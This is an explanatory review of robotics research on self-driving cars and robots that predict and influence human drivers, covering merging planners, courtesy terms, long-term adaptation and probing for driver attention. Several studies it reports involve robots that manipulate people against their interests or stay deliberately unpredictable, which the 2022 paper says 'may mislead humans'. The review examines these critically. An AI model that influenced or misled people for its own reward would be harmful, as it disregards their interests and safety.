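The method also requires the driver to know what the car is about to do. Sadigh argues that the plans are short enough for a driver to guess the rest from the car's movement so far. The car carries out only the first step of each plan before calculating a new one, so it can react if the driver does something unexpected.

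Replanning may come too late in a tight merge. If one driver in ten fails to brake, merging in the example is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the car should wait. Merging is the better choice only if the chance of braking exceeds about 95%. A planner that considers only the driver's single best response overlooks this risk. The car can reduce the risk by finding out what kind of driver is in the next lane, for instance by edging over and watching the reaction. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that allows for drivers who are not perfectly rational. It also uses a simplified long-term game to guide the detailed short-term plan, so the car can account for later consequences.

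### What drivers did in the simulator

In the 2016 experiments, the car had a basic reward for avoiding collisions and driving fast. The researchers then added a term for something they wanted the other driver to do. They first ran the planner with simulated drivers, then tested it with ten people who had each held a licence for at least two years. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to control a car shown from above on a screen.

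| Reward added for | What the car did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| A slower driver | Merged in front | They drove more slowly: F(1, 160) = 228.5, p < 0.0001 |
| A driver further left or right | Blocked two lanes | They moved to the intended side: F(2, 227) = 55.6, p < 0.0001 |
| A driver who crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | They went first more often: χ²(1, 129) = 106.4, p < 0.0001 |

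The F and χ² values compare the differences between conditions with the random variation in the data. All three effects are far too large to be plausibly due to chance. A model based on one driver was good enough for the car to influence ten others in the intended direction, although they did not respond exactly as the model predicted.

Nobody had programmed the car to reverse at intersections. The planner found this manoeuvre because the learned reward made going more attractive to the driver when the car was further back. This is an advantage over hand-written rules, which engineers would have to devise for every situation.

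The human model's contribution to the effect is less clear. The thesis describes a comparison between two reward functions, one with the added term and one without. Dragan instead describes the baseline as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, and Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly calls it a car without a human model. If the thesis is right about the design, the user study shows that the car can influence people when it is rewarded for doing so, but doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting their response.

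In a poster on the method, Sadigh and colleagues show a car that merges behind a human driver when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, and ahead when it expects the driver to brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that planning with a model of human behaviour is more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles.

The ten drivers' immediate responses are also little evidence of how drivers would adapt over time. Over repeated encounters, drivers might learn to ignore a car that often cuts in, or stop braking for it. The planner could not predict this change because its model of the driver is static.

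### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars on the road

Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) applied the same planner to a public goal in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*. Automated cars can follow one another closely, in a group called a platoon, but they need a longer gap behind a human driver, so a road holds more cars if the automated ones travel together.

The average length of road per car is

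- L + α²h̄ + (1 − α²)h, when the cars are in random order
- L + αh̄ + (1 − α)h, when all the automated cars are together

where L is the length of a car, α is the share of cars that are automated, h̄ is the short gap between automated cars and h is the ordinary gap. The first formula has α² because a short gap needs two automated cars in a row. With 4-metre cars, gaps of 11 and 30 metres, and half the cars automated, each car takes up 29.25 metres in random order and 24.5 metres when sorted. A kilometre of lane then holds about 41 cars instead of 34.

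Sorting can at most double capacity, and with these lengths it can add at most about 20%. That could still shorten delays a great deal in heavy traffic. Lazar and colleagues calculate that 20% more capacity would halve the delay, using a standard formula in which congestion delays grow with the fourth power of traffic relative to capacity.

To sort the traffic, the automated cars first move to their assigned lanes. If a human driver is in a lane meant only for automated cars, the automated car in front slows down until the driver moves to the right. The automated cars then close the gaps. In a simulation with 20 cars on a two-lane road, this produced capacities between those of unsorted and perfectly sorted traffic, with a few exceptions that the researchers attribute to the small number of cars. Capacity was closer to that of perfectly sorted traffic when fewer of the cars were automated.

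The human drivers were simulated too, and each automated car considered its influence on only one of them. Lazar and colleagues warn that differences between real people could greatly affect the results. A driver who responds to a slow car by braking, hooting or overtaking on the wrong side would disrupt the automated car's plan.

### Why the planner can manipulate people

Lazar and colleagues point out that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the driver. This can happen because the planner uses the driver's reward, R_H, only to predict what the driver will do, and does not include it in the total that the car maximises.

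If the driver's reward for braking in the merging example changes from −3 to −90, perhaps because the driver has to brake so hard that a passenger gets hurt, the driver still prefers braking to a crash. The car's prediction is therefore the same, and it still merges and gets 10 points. The planner has the −90 in its model of the driver but gives it no weight when choosing the car's action.

A more accurate human model would make the car better at influencing the other driver to its own advantage, so it would not solve this problem. The car's basic reward discourages collisions, which gives the other driver some protection, but the objective does not protect that driver's comfort or time unless engineers add a term for it.

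A car's influence on other drivers is not always harmful. Human drivers also merge expecting someone to let them in, and a car that never does so may hold up everyone behind it. Making one driver brake slightly to avoid that delay can be reasonable. But the same planner will slow a driver down simply because its reward is higher when that driver goes slower, as in the first simulator scenario. The capacity scheme is harder to judge, because drivers who have to leave their lane may benefit from better traffic flow but have no say in the decision.

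### Making the car courteous

One response is to include the other driver's reward in the car's objective. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) use a "selfishness factor" to set how much weight that reward gets. They tested six values of the factor with 21 people in a simulator where the two cars had to merge into each other's lanes. The factor affected how long both cars took.

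Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed a term that compares the driver's situation with an alternative:

car's total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in the alternative, and λ sets the weight of courtesy. The car incurs a penalty if the driver is worse off than in the alternative, but gets no bonus if the driver is better off. Sun and colleagues base this asymmetry on evidence that people give losses more weight than gains.

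They consider three alternatives:

- The car is not on the road at all.
- The car does whatever is best for the driver.
- The car carries on as before, for example at the same speed.

In the merging example, the driver's cost is 3 if the car merges and 0 in any of these alternatives. The car's reward is therefore 10 − 3λ for merging and 4 for waiting, so it merges if λ is below 2 and waits if λ is above 2. If the driver's cost of braking is 90, the car waits for any λ above about 0.07, so even a small courtesy term prevents the worst behaviour.

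The simulations by Sun and colleagues had similar results. As λ increased, the car left a larger gap when it merged, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver was going slightly faster in another run, the courteous car merged behind the driver. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left across the driver's path and forced the driver to brake, while a courteous one waited.

When the driver wanted to turn right into the car's path, whether the car gave way depended on which alternative its effect on the driver was measured against. The car gave way when the alternative was a world in which it was absent or fully cooperative, because going first would have left the driver worse off than in that world. It went first when the alternative was a world in which it carried on, since the driver then lost nothing by comparison.

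Sun and colleagues say that penalising the driver's whole cost could make the car too conservative, because it would be penalised for costs it had not caused. This argument works for only some of the alternatives. C_alt is fixed when the car chooses a plan, and subtracting the same number from every plan's cost doesn't change which plan is best. The subtraction can affect the choice only when C_H falls below C_alt, because the penalty then stops at zero. If the alternative is a fully cooperative car, C_H can never be lower than C_alt, so the car chooses the same plan as it would if it simply added λ times the driver's cost to its own.

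Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of a California highway, learned reward weights from 100 with and without the courtesy term, and simulated the remaining 53. With the courtesy term, the simulated paths were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

This suggests that drivers take account of the people they merge in front of, but it isn't conclusive. Adding courtesy also changed the other weights. The penalty for jerky acceleration or braking became more than 100 times as large, and the weight on driving near the speed limit fell by a similar factor. These changes may account for some of the gentler merging. Drivers also have a selfish reason to leave a gap, because it reduces the risk of a collision from behind.

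### What a courtesy term misses

A courtesy term discourages the car from leaving other drivers worse off, but it doesn't stop the car from influencing them. If the car gets a driver to change lanes and the driver can go just as fast and comfortably in the new lane, the penalty is zero. The cost function used by Sun and colleagues covers speed, comfort, progress towards the goal and safety. It has no term for a driver's annoyance at a car that blocks two lanes, or confusion at one that reverses at an intersection.

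The term also allows the car to inconvenience the other driver whenever its own gain is large enough. The required gain depends on λ, which Sun and colleagues admit is difficult to set. Engineers could learn λ from human drivers, but the car would then be only as courteous as those drivers, some of whom cut people off.

Comparing the plan with what the car was already doing creates another loophole. If the car is already speeding towards a gap, continuing to do so would also be bad for the other driver, so taking the gap a moment later may add no penalty. This can happen without any intent on the planner's part. An engineer could avoid the problem by comparing the plan with one of the other alternatives, but the car would then give way more often.

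Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience another. In one simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past an obstruction. With a high enough λ, it first backed up to block the vehicle behind it, so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. The formula included no courtesy towards the vehicle behind. Sun and colleagues note that being courteous to everyone becomes difficult when many people are on the road.

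No real driver encountered the courteous car in these tests. It might cause less resentment than an aggressive car, but people could also learn that it gives way and start cutting in front of it. The courtesy term can't account for this, because it relies on a model of a driver whose preferences and responses never change.

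## What people did after repeated encounters with such a car

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a car with a leader-follower planner would keep its influence over drivers who met it 36 times. At first the car could make them slow down or give way, but over time they learned to ignore or avoid it.

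### Thirty-six encounters

Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

The planner used two reward functions:

- car's reward = −(driver's speed) − 10 if the cars collide
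- driver's reward = driver's speed − 10 if the driver is off the road − 100 if the cars collide

The published formula deducts the 10 points for being on the road, but participants earned points for staying on it, so this must be a misprint.

The planner modelled drivers as trying to maximise the score on their screens, so its model of their goals was more accurate than a real car's would be. The car's and driver's rewards conflict, since the car loses a point for every unit of speed the driver gains. The penalty for a collision is also ten times larger for the driver than for the car. The planner can therefore move the car into the driver's path, predicting that the driver will brake.

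Drivers might have made more progress simply because they got better at the simulator with practice, so the researchers first had the in-person drivers practise in each setting, without autonomous cars, until they consistently reached expert-level scores. This makes general driving skill an unlikely explanation for the results. But no comparison group encountered a car that wasn't designed to slow them down, so some of the change could reflect practice at getting past other cars in general.

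| Change from first to last encounter | Online: passed more often? | In person: made more progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | Not significantly (p = 0.248) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| All settings | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. The in-person drivers learned to anticipate the car's manoeuvres and avoid them. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the example of a driver who changes lanes and passes on the right when the car merges left.

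### Why a static model repeats an action that has stopped working

The planner treated every encounter as a new game, so it kept making the same prediction however often the driver had proved it wrong.

Suppose the car gains 10 points if it tries to merge ahead of a driver and the driver yields, but loses 5 points if the driver speeds up and closes the gap. It always gains 4 points by waiting. The driver yields at the first encounter. After that, the driver speeds up if the car tried to merge last time, and yields if it waited.

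| Encounter | Car with static model | Points | Car with dynamic model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merges, driver yields | 10 | Merges, driver yields | 10 |
| 2 | Merges, driver speeds up | −5 | Waits | 4 |
| 3 | Merges, driver speeds up | −5 | Merges, driver yields | 10 |
| Total | | 0 | | 24 |

The static planner predicts 10 points every time, so it always merges. Re-estimating the driver's reward after the failure at the second encounter would help somewhat, because the car would then wait at the third and finish with 9 points. But the planner's model would still leave out that the car's merging had made the driver resist, and that waiting once would make the driver yield again.

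### Letting the driver's responses change

Sagheb and colleagues propose a driver model that changes at two speeds:

- driver's action = π(s, z)
- next strategy: z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)
- next response rules: φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here, s is the cars' positions and movements, and a_R and a_H are the actions of the car and the driver. The strategy z describes how the driver is driving now, such as defensively or aggressively. The parameters φ describe how that strategy responds to events. In the example, φ is "slow down if the car merges" at the first encounter. It becomes "speed up if the car merges" after a merge and changes back after the car has waited. The function g_l describes these slower changes in φ.

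The car can observe s but has to infer z and φ from what the driver does. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over all the encounters. This problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, because the car can observe only part of the state. An action can bring reward immediately, change how the driver will respond later, or reveal what kind of driver this is.

The car in the example might give even odds to its driver resisting after a merge or always yielding. After the first merge, a second one is then worth 2.5 points on average, less than the 4 points for waiting. But if ten encounters remain, merging again is worthwhile because it shows how the driver responds. It earns 100 points if the driver always yields, because the car can then merge every time, and 55 if the driver resists and the car goes back to alternating between waiting and merging. The average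 is 77.5 points, compared with 70 for alternating throughout with either driver.

Earlier methods are special cases of this model. The leader-follower planner leaves out φ. Other methods let the strategy z change but keep φ fixed, so they can account for a driver who switches between habits but not one who develops new ones.

Even with this flexibility, engineers still have to make assumptions about which response rules are possible and how they might change. In one simulation, the driver became more assertive if the car had merged ahead in more than three of the last six encounters, and more defensive after a crash. The planner's φ had the same two options, assertive or defensive. Over 100 encounters, the car with the dynamic model slowed this driver more and had fewer collisions than one with a static model. This is a useful check on the method, but real drivers may change in ways the engineers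 did not include.

### A drone and 20 more drivers

The researchers then tested whether robots could keep their influence over real people. In a study also reported in the 2022 paper, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly flew across their path. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times per version. The baseline version used the leader-follower planner and always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance.

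The other drone used a simplified version of the dynamic model and received a bonus for being hard to read:

drone's total = task reward + λ × uncertainty about the drone's goals

The drone estimates how uncertain the person is about its goal, and λ sets the weight of that uncertainty. Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. If the person thinks two goals are equally likely, such as avoiding collisions and not caring about them, the entropy is 1 bit. If the person is 90% sure of one of them, it is 0.47 bits. With λ = 10, the drone would earn 10 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close.

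The study measured influence by how long the drone spent backing up. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up than the baseline drone (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). However, the test treats hundreds of crossings by the same 11 people as separate observations, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The measure also depends partly on the drone's own rule for when to reverse. The evidence that people adapted to the baseline drone was weak. It backed up for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

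The driving study was closer to the original one. Twenty people drove in two settings, a highway and an intersection, after practising for about five minutes in each. In each setting they met three cars 30 times, for 180 encounters per person. One car used the static model, another used the static model with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the full dynamic model. All three had the same reward for slowing the driver down.

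Both on the highway and at the intersection, drivers made significantly less progress with the dynamic model than with either baseline, and the car earned more reward (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The dynamic model also led to fewer collisions than either baseline at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people had clearer expectations about who should go first at an intersection, whereas on the highway they could keep weaving between lanes to get past.

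These results support the claim that the dynamic model gives a car more influence over repeated encounters. However, the tests compare averages over all the encounters, so they don't directly show whether the influence faded more slowly. The cars also differed in how they searched for a plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human model.

Drivers found the dynamic car harder to predict than both baselines, including the one with random noise, and said they had to change their own driving more. The car might have kept its influence because it anticipated how drivers would change, or because drivers could not work out what it would do. Adding noise did not produce the same effect, but noise is a crude form of unpredictability. A better comparison would be a car with a static model that was equally hard to predict.

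All these encounters took place within a short experiment. Evidence from real traffic would help, but according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), there are not yet any large datasets that track how drivers' behaviour changes as they meet more automated cars.

### Keeping influence is not the same as protecting people

Sagheb and colleagues define a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than its initial policy and changes what the person does, whether or not the person benefits. The paper describes the car's purpose as keeping drivers at a safe speed, but the car's reward function has no speed limit. Slowing a driver from 40 to 30 metres per second earns the car the same reward as slowing one from 20 to 10. Because the reward uses the driver's forward speed, the car would earn even more if the driver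 reversed.

Learning to resist such a car may be desirable from a driver's point of view. Participants scored more points by making progress, and someone who learns to get past an obstructive car without crashing has become a better driver. But resistance is undesirable if the car is slowing someone who is speeding through a town. The original study recorded whether people passed and how far they got, and these measures can't distinguish between the two cases.

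An experiment on undesirable adaptation needs a measure that doesn't depend on the robot's reward, such as collisions or speeding. In the follow-up studies, the best evidence that the dynamic model helped the drivers as well as the car is that there were fewer collisions at the intersection. The drivers also made less progress, which isn't evidence that they benefited.

Unpredictability also has drawbacks for the people around the robot. The 2022 paper suggests that robots "may *mislead* humans" to keep their influence. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, measured how drivers felt about this approach. Thirty people drove in a simulator and encountered each of three cars 20 times as it tried to merge ahead of them. One car behaved transparently and was accommodating. Another tried to keep drivers uncertain about whether it would yield. The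 third switched to unpredictable driving when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Transparent car | Unpredictable car | Switching car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust in the car's safety | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Drivers took advantage of the transparent car and made more progress as the encounters went on. The switching car held them back about as well as the unpredictable car did and kept slightly more of their trust, but drivers were less comfortable with both than with the transparent car. There seems to be a trade-off between stopping drivers from taking advantage of the car and keeping them comfortable, at least for the kinds of car in this study.

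It is less clear that a car must be unpredictable to keep its influence. In the BAIT simulations, an assertive but predictable car did no better than the transparent one. This result partly follows from the researchers' assumptions, because they programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the car was predictable. They did not test the assertive, predictable car with real drivers.

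*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) uses "manipulation" to mean influence that a robot exerts regardless of users' interests or even against them. It warns that the risk is greatest in long-term interactions, because the influence can build up.

One could also reward the robot for keeping people's behaviour steady. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, added such a term:

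total reward = (1 − w) × task reward − w × change in the other agent's strategy

The robot's reward includes a term, with a weight w from 0 to 1, that penalises it when the other agent's strategy changes. In simulations, this term made it easier for the robot to learn a good response, because the other agent stopped changing. But preventing change is useful only if people already behave well. A driver who tailgates every day has a stable strategy, and the term would penalise the robot if that driver improved.

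### When people bully a cautious car

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied an adaptation that is easier to call undesirable. Online participants played 20 rounds of a game in which they and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

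In the control group, the automated car always backed off if a person drove onto the bridge out of turn. One participant wrote that they did whatever helped them win, since the car was "completely submissive". In the experimental group, the car was just as cautious until someone bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge first and crossed so slowly that the person could earn no more than two cents. If the person behaved fairly in that round, the car became cooperative again.

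About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. Among those who did, all 16 in the control group bullied it more than once, compared with 17 of 31 in the experimental group (p = 0.0016). People in the experimental group were more likely to describe their own driving as fair (73% versus 32%).

This is good evidence that a car's response can reduce an unwanted adaptation. Unlike the studies by Sagheb and colleagues, the experiment used a right-of-way rule to judge people's behaviour, rather than the car's own reward. The planner used a very simple model of people, in which they choose whatever earns them the most, and it chose a punishment that limited their earnings without causing a crash. Like the fading steering guidance, the punishment worked by making the unwanted behaviour less rewarding.

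This punishment would be harder to use on a real road. The car would have to meet the same driver again and recognise them, and blocking a bridge for 18 seconds would also punish everyone waiting behind. The punishing car also sounded its horn, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment.

### Robots that help people adapt

A robot can also use a model of adaptation to help people understand it. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues had people clear a table with a robot arm over three rounds. The robot could not see one bin, so it might knock another bin off the table when it reached for the nearest bottle. It also couldn't lift the farthest bottle unless someone emptied it first. The robot's software included these limits, but the participants did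 not know about them.

The person and the robot shared a reward, the number of objects they put in the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves bin | Also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Earlier work by Nikolaidis and others had modelled people as either adopting the robot's whole strategy or keeping their own. In this model, described in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), people base their decisions on recent interactions and differ in "adaptability", their inclination to adapt. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that robots using the model performed better with people than robots that only adapted to the person, and that people gave both kinds of robot similar ratings for trust.

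The newer model assumes partial adaptation. When the robot tries an action, the person learns the rewards in that action's row of the table with probability α, and learns nothing about the other rows. Nikolaidis and colleagues set α to 0.9 and compared this with a model of complete adaptation, in which the person has the same chance of learning the whole table from a single action.

Under the partial model, the robot should try to pick up both bottles in the first round, although it will fail. It expects 0 points in that round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, or about 7.6 in total. Under the complete model, the robot starts with the nearest bottle, because that earns 1 point and should teach the person just as much. It then tries both bottles and expects a total of about 8.6. But if people adapt only partially, they will have learned only to move the bin, not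 to empty the bottle. The robot then earns nothing in the second round, and its expected total is only 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

Sixty people worked with robots that used one model or the other. With the partial model, the team's reward was 42% higher when the robot had to infer whether the person had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked the person and gave the robot the answer. This is strong evidence for the human model, because the two robots differed only in their assumptions about people's learning.

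The model still overestimated how quickly people learned. After seeing the robot fail, only 73% knew to empty the bottle in the second round, compared with the assumed 90%. The model also assumes that people never forget and always choose the best action they know of. In simulations with many more rounds, the partial model's advantage shrank because people eventually learned the robot's limits either way.

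The table-clearing robot failed on purpose to reveal what it couldn't do, while the drone tried to hide its goals. Both planned on the assumption that the person would learn from experience. They treated people differently because the robot and the person had the same reward, whereas the drone gained when the person gave way.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, gave a robot arm a reward function that penalised it for any error in the operator's understanding of how it moved, and for changing the operator's commands. They trained a neural network on data from 12 people to predict how an operator's understanding would develop. The robot then taught ten other people by exaggerating its tendency to drift to one side, so that they noticed it sooner. These people's commands were significantly closer to the best ones than when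 they learned without help (p = 0.001). The sessions lasted a few minutes, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement persisted. In most of their simulations, the robot stopped intervening once the simulated person understood it well enough.

Teaching people how a robot moves is fairly uncontroversial, because there is a correct answer. Deciding what counts as help is harder when a robot changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide which of a person's past, present or future preferences an AI system should serve, and finds that each one either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The courtesy term for self-driving cars has the same problem. If drivers get so used to cars cutting in that they stop minding, a term based on their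 current preferences will no longer discourage the car from doing it.

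## Inferring whether another driver is paying attention

A planner that merges because it predicts another driver will brake depends on that driver paying attention. Some cars monitor their own driver with a camera, but they can't monitor the driver in the next lane this way. The planner has to treat that person's attention or driving style as a hidden state and infer it from how their car moves.

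### Updating the belief

The car's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states. After each action by the driver, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(driver's action | situation, car's action, θ)

Here θ is the hidden state, such as "attentive" or "distracted". Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.5 in each and edges towards the driver's lane. An attentive driver brakes with probability 0.8 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes, the probability of attention becomes

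(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the driver doesn't brake, it falls to 0.2.

One reaction may not be enough to act on. In the earlier merging example, merging was the better choice only if the driver was more than about 95% likely to brake. Suppose an attentive driver would brake for a full merge 99% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. After the driver brakes in response to one nudge, the car predicts an 83% chance of braking for the merge. After two such responses it predicts 94%, and after three 98%, if each response is independent evidence.

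A car that stays in the middle of its lane learns much less about the other driver. Attentive and distracted drivers both keep driving as before, so the car's belief that the driver is attentive stays near 0.5 however long it watches.

### Rewarding the car for learning

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave their nested planner a reason to provoke a reaction. They added the expected reduction in uncertainty to its reward:

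car's reward = H(b) − H(b′) + λ × task reward

b is the belief before the driver reacts, b′ is the belief afterwards, and H is entropy. The unpredictable drone in the previous section earned points for keeping people uncertain about its goals. This car earns points for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. The task reward covers aims such as avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight.

In the example above, the entropy is 1 bit before the nudge and 0.72 bits after either reaction, so the nudge gains 0.28 bits. A sharper swerve might make an attentive driver brake 95% of the time and a distracted one 5%, for a gain of 0.71 bits. Suppose the added danger costs 1 point of task reward for the nudge and 10 for the swerve:

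| Weight on the task (λ) | Stay in lane | Nudge | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.22 | −4.29 |

The car swerves in the first case, nudges in the second and stays in its lane in the third. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

The planner also needs a model of the human for each hidden state. The researchers learned one reward function from driving recorded in a simulator, then reduced its weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. They kept the original planner's assumption that drivers know the car's short-term plan, which is an odd assumption to make about someone looking at a phone.

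### Eight drivers and a phone game

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They paid attention to the road in some drives and played a game on a phone in others. The automated car either probed them or updated its belief passively, and it tried to avoid collisions in both cases. Each person drove in all four conditions.

| Probe | Attentive drivers | Distracted drivers | Car's next move if the driver was distracted |
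|---|---|---|---|
| Edges into the driver's lane | Kept a larger distance | Kept a smaller distance | Returned to its own lane |
| Brakes in front of the driver | Kept a larger distance | Kept a smaller distance | Braked less |
| Inches into an intersection | Slowed down and did not cross | Were less likely to slow down | Stopped or backed up |

The car assigned "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, across both versions of the car. Probing gave more accurate beliefs than passive observation for both groups (p < 0.0001), but the paper shows the gain only in graphs. The analysis used many moments from each person's drives, so the result is less certain for drivers in general than the tiny p-value suggests.

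The comparison isolates the benefit of probing, because both cars used the same human model to interpret their observations. But the experiment measured the accuracy of the cars' beliefs, which is useful only if it leads to better driving. The 2018 follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that probing also improved efficiency.

The car can also misread a driver who fits neither of its two possible states. Sadigh and colleagues note that an aggressive driver who sees the nudge may speed up. An aggressive driver who instead holds the same speed would look distracted to the car, despite having noticed the nudge and refused to give way.

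### Probing for speed and following distance

Driving style can be just as hard to observe, because a driver stuck behind a slow car seems to want to go slowly. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a car that tries to find out how fast the driver behind it would like to go. The car keeps a probability for each of 30 possible speeds and alternates between observing for five seconds and probing for five seconds.

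Unlike in the 2016 objective, the car chooses probing actions that it expects to change its belief the most, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a reaction lowers the probability of some state from 90% to 50%. The 2016 entropy term is negative for that outcome because the car has become less certain, but the divergence is positive because the belief has changed.

| | Actively probed estimate | Passive estimate | Reference value |
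|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed, after 50 s | 23.56 m/s | 19.86 m/s | 25 m/s (simulated driver's setting) |
| Desired distance, after 70 s | 48 m | 109 m | 42 m (average on a real highway) |

The car then used its estimates to influence the driver. In the first simulation, it blocked any driver whose estimated desired speed was above 23 m/s, to get them to move to the faster lane. The simulated driver changed lanes and ended up going 20% faster. The passive car would not have blocked this driver. But the probing car's estimate was only 0.56 m/s above the cutoff, so with a slightly larger error it would not have blocked the driver either.

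In the second simulation, both cars had to leave a lane that was ending. The automated car merged first and slowed down to open a gap for the driver behind. With the estimate it got from probing, it could make a smaller gap, which reduced the total acceleration and braking of the surrounding traffic by 38%.

The simulations show that passive observation can be badly misleading when the car itself is restricting what the driver can do. But all the simulated drivers followed a standard car-following formula with fixed settings, so the results can't show whether a real driver would put up with over a minute of intermittent probing.

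### What a probe costs the other driver

The driver being probed bears part of the risk and may get nothing in return. The risk is greatest with distracted drivers, whom the car most needs to identify. In the first example, a distracted driver fails to brake for the nudge 80% of the time, and the car must then get out of the way. In the 2016 user study, the car was more cautious with distracted drivers, but the study used a simulator, where backing off too late could not hurt anyone.

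Waiting also has drawbacks. Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* that a car that brakes until everyone's intentions are clear can cause congestion and force others to brake hard. A small, early nudge could be safer than a long hesitation at the end of a merging lane.

To a driver in the next lane, however, a car that is gathering information looks much like one that is pushing in. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed. They warn that people might not always react well, and that a defensive driver may become more aggressive. Their planner can't represent this change because their model keeps θ fixed throughout the interaction. A distracted driver might also look up when the car moves over. That would help, but the car's estimate of the driver's attention would then be out of date.

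Drivers could also adapt over repeated encounters, as they did with the car that kept trying to slow them down. Suppose attentive drivers learn that nudges are harmless and now brake for only 30% of them, while distracted drivers still brake for 20%. If a driver was equally likely to be attentive or distracted before the nudge, one who doesn't brake has a 47% chance of being attentive. A car that still uses the original figures puts the chance at 20%. It may probe again to make sure, which gives drivers more reason to ignore its nudges.

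Some drivers might respond strategically. A driver who realises that the car will merge if they brake has a reason to hold their speed. Dragan notes that people act differently when they know a robot is learning from them, such as when a teacher exaggerates to make a point. None of these probing studies followed real drivers long enough to measure either kind of adaptation.

### Limits on probing

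In the 2016 planner, only the task reward discourages dangerous probes, so a large enough gain in information can outweigh the danger. Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, criticise hand-designed rewards for probing because they are hard to tune and can perform inconsistently. Their planner has no separate reward for information. It accounts for what the car might observe later and how the car would act on each observation, so information has value only if it improves the car's later driving. A car about to leave the motorway would gain nothing by testing a driver it will never need to merge with, although the 2016 planner's entropy term would still reward the test.

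Hu and colleagues also added a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a collision is imminent. They demonstrated the combination with cars one-tenth of normal size, in which one car tried to overtake another that was programmed to make way:

- A planner that allowed for the filter but did not probe was too cautious to overtake.
- A planner that probed without allowing for the filter overtook aggressively and triggered emergency overrides after near misses.
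- The full planner, which probed and tried to avoid situations that would trigger the filter, balanced safety and efficiency better than either.

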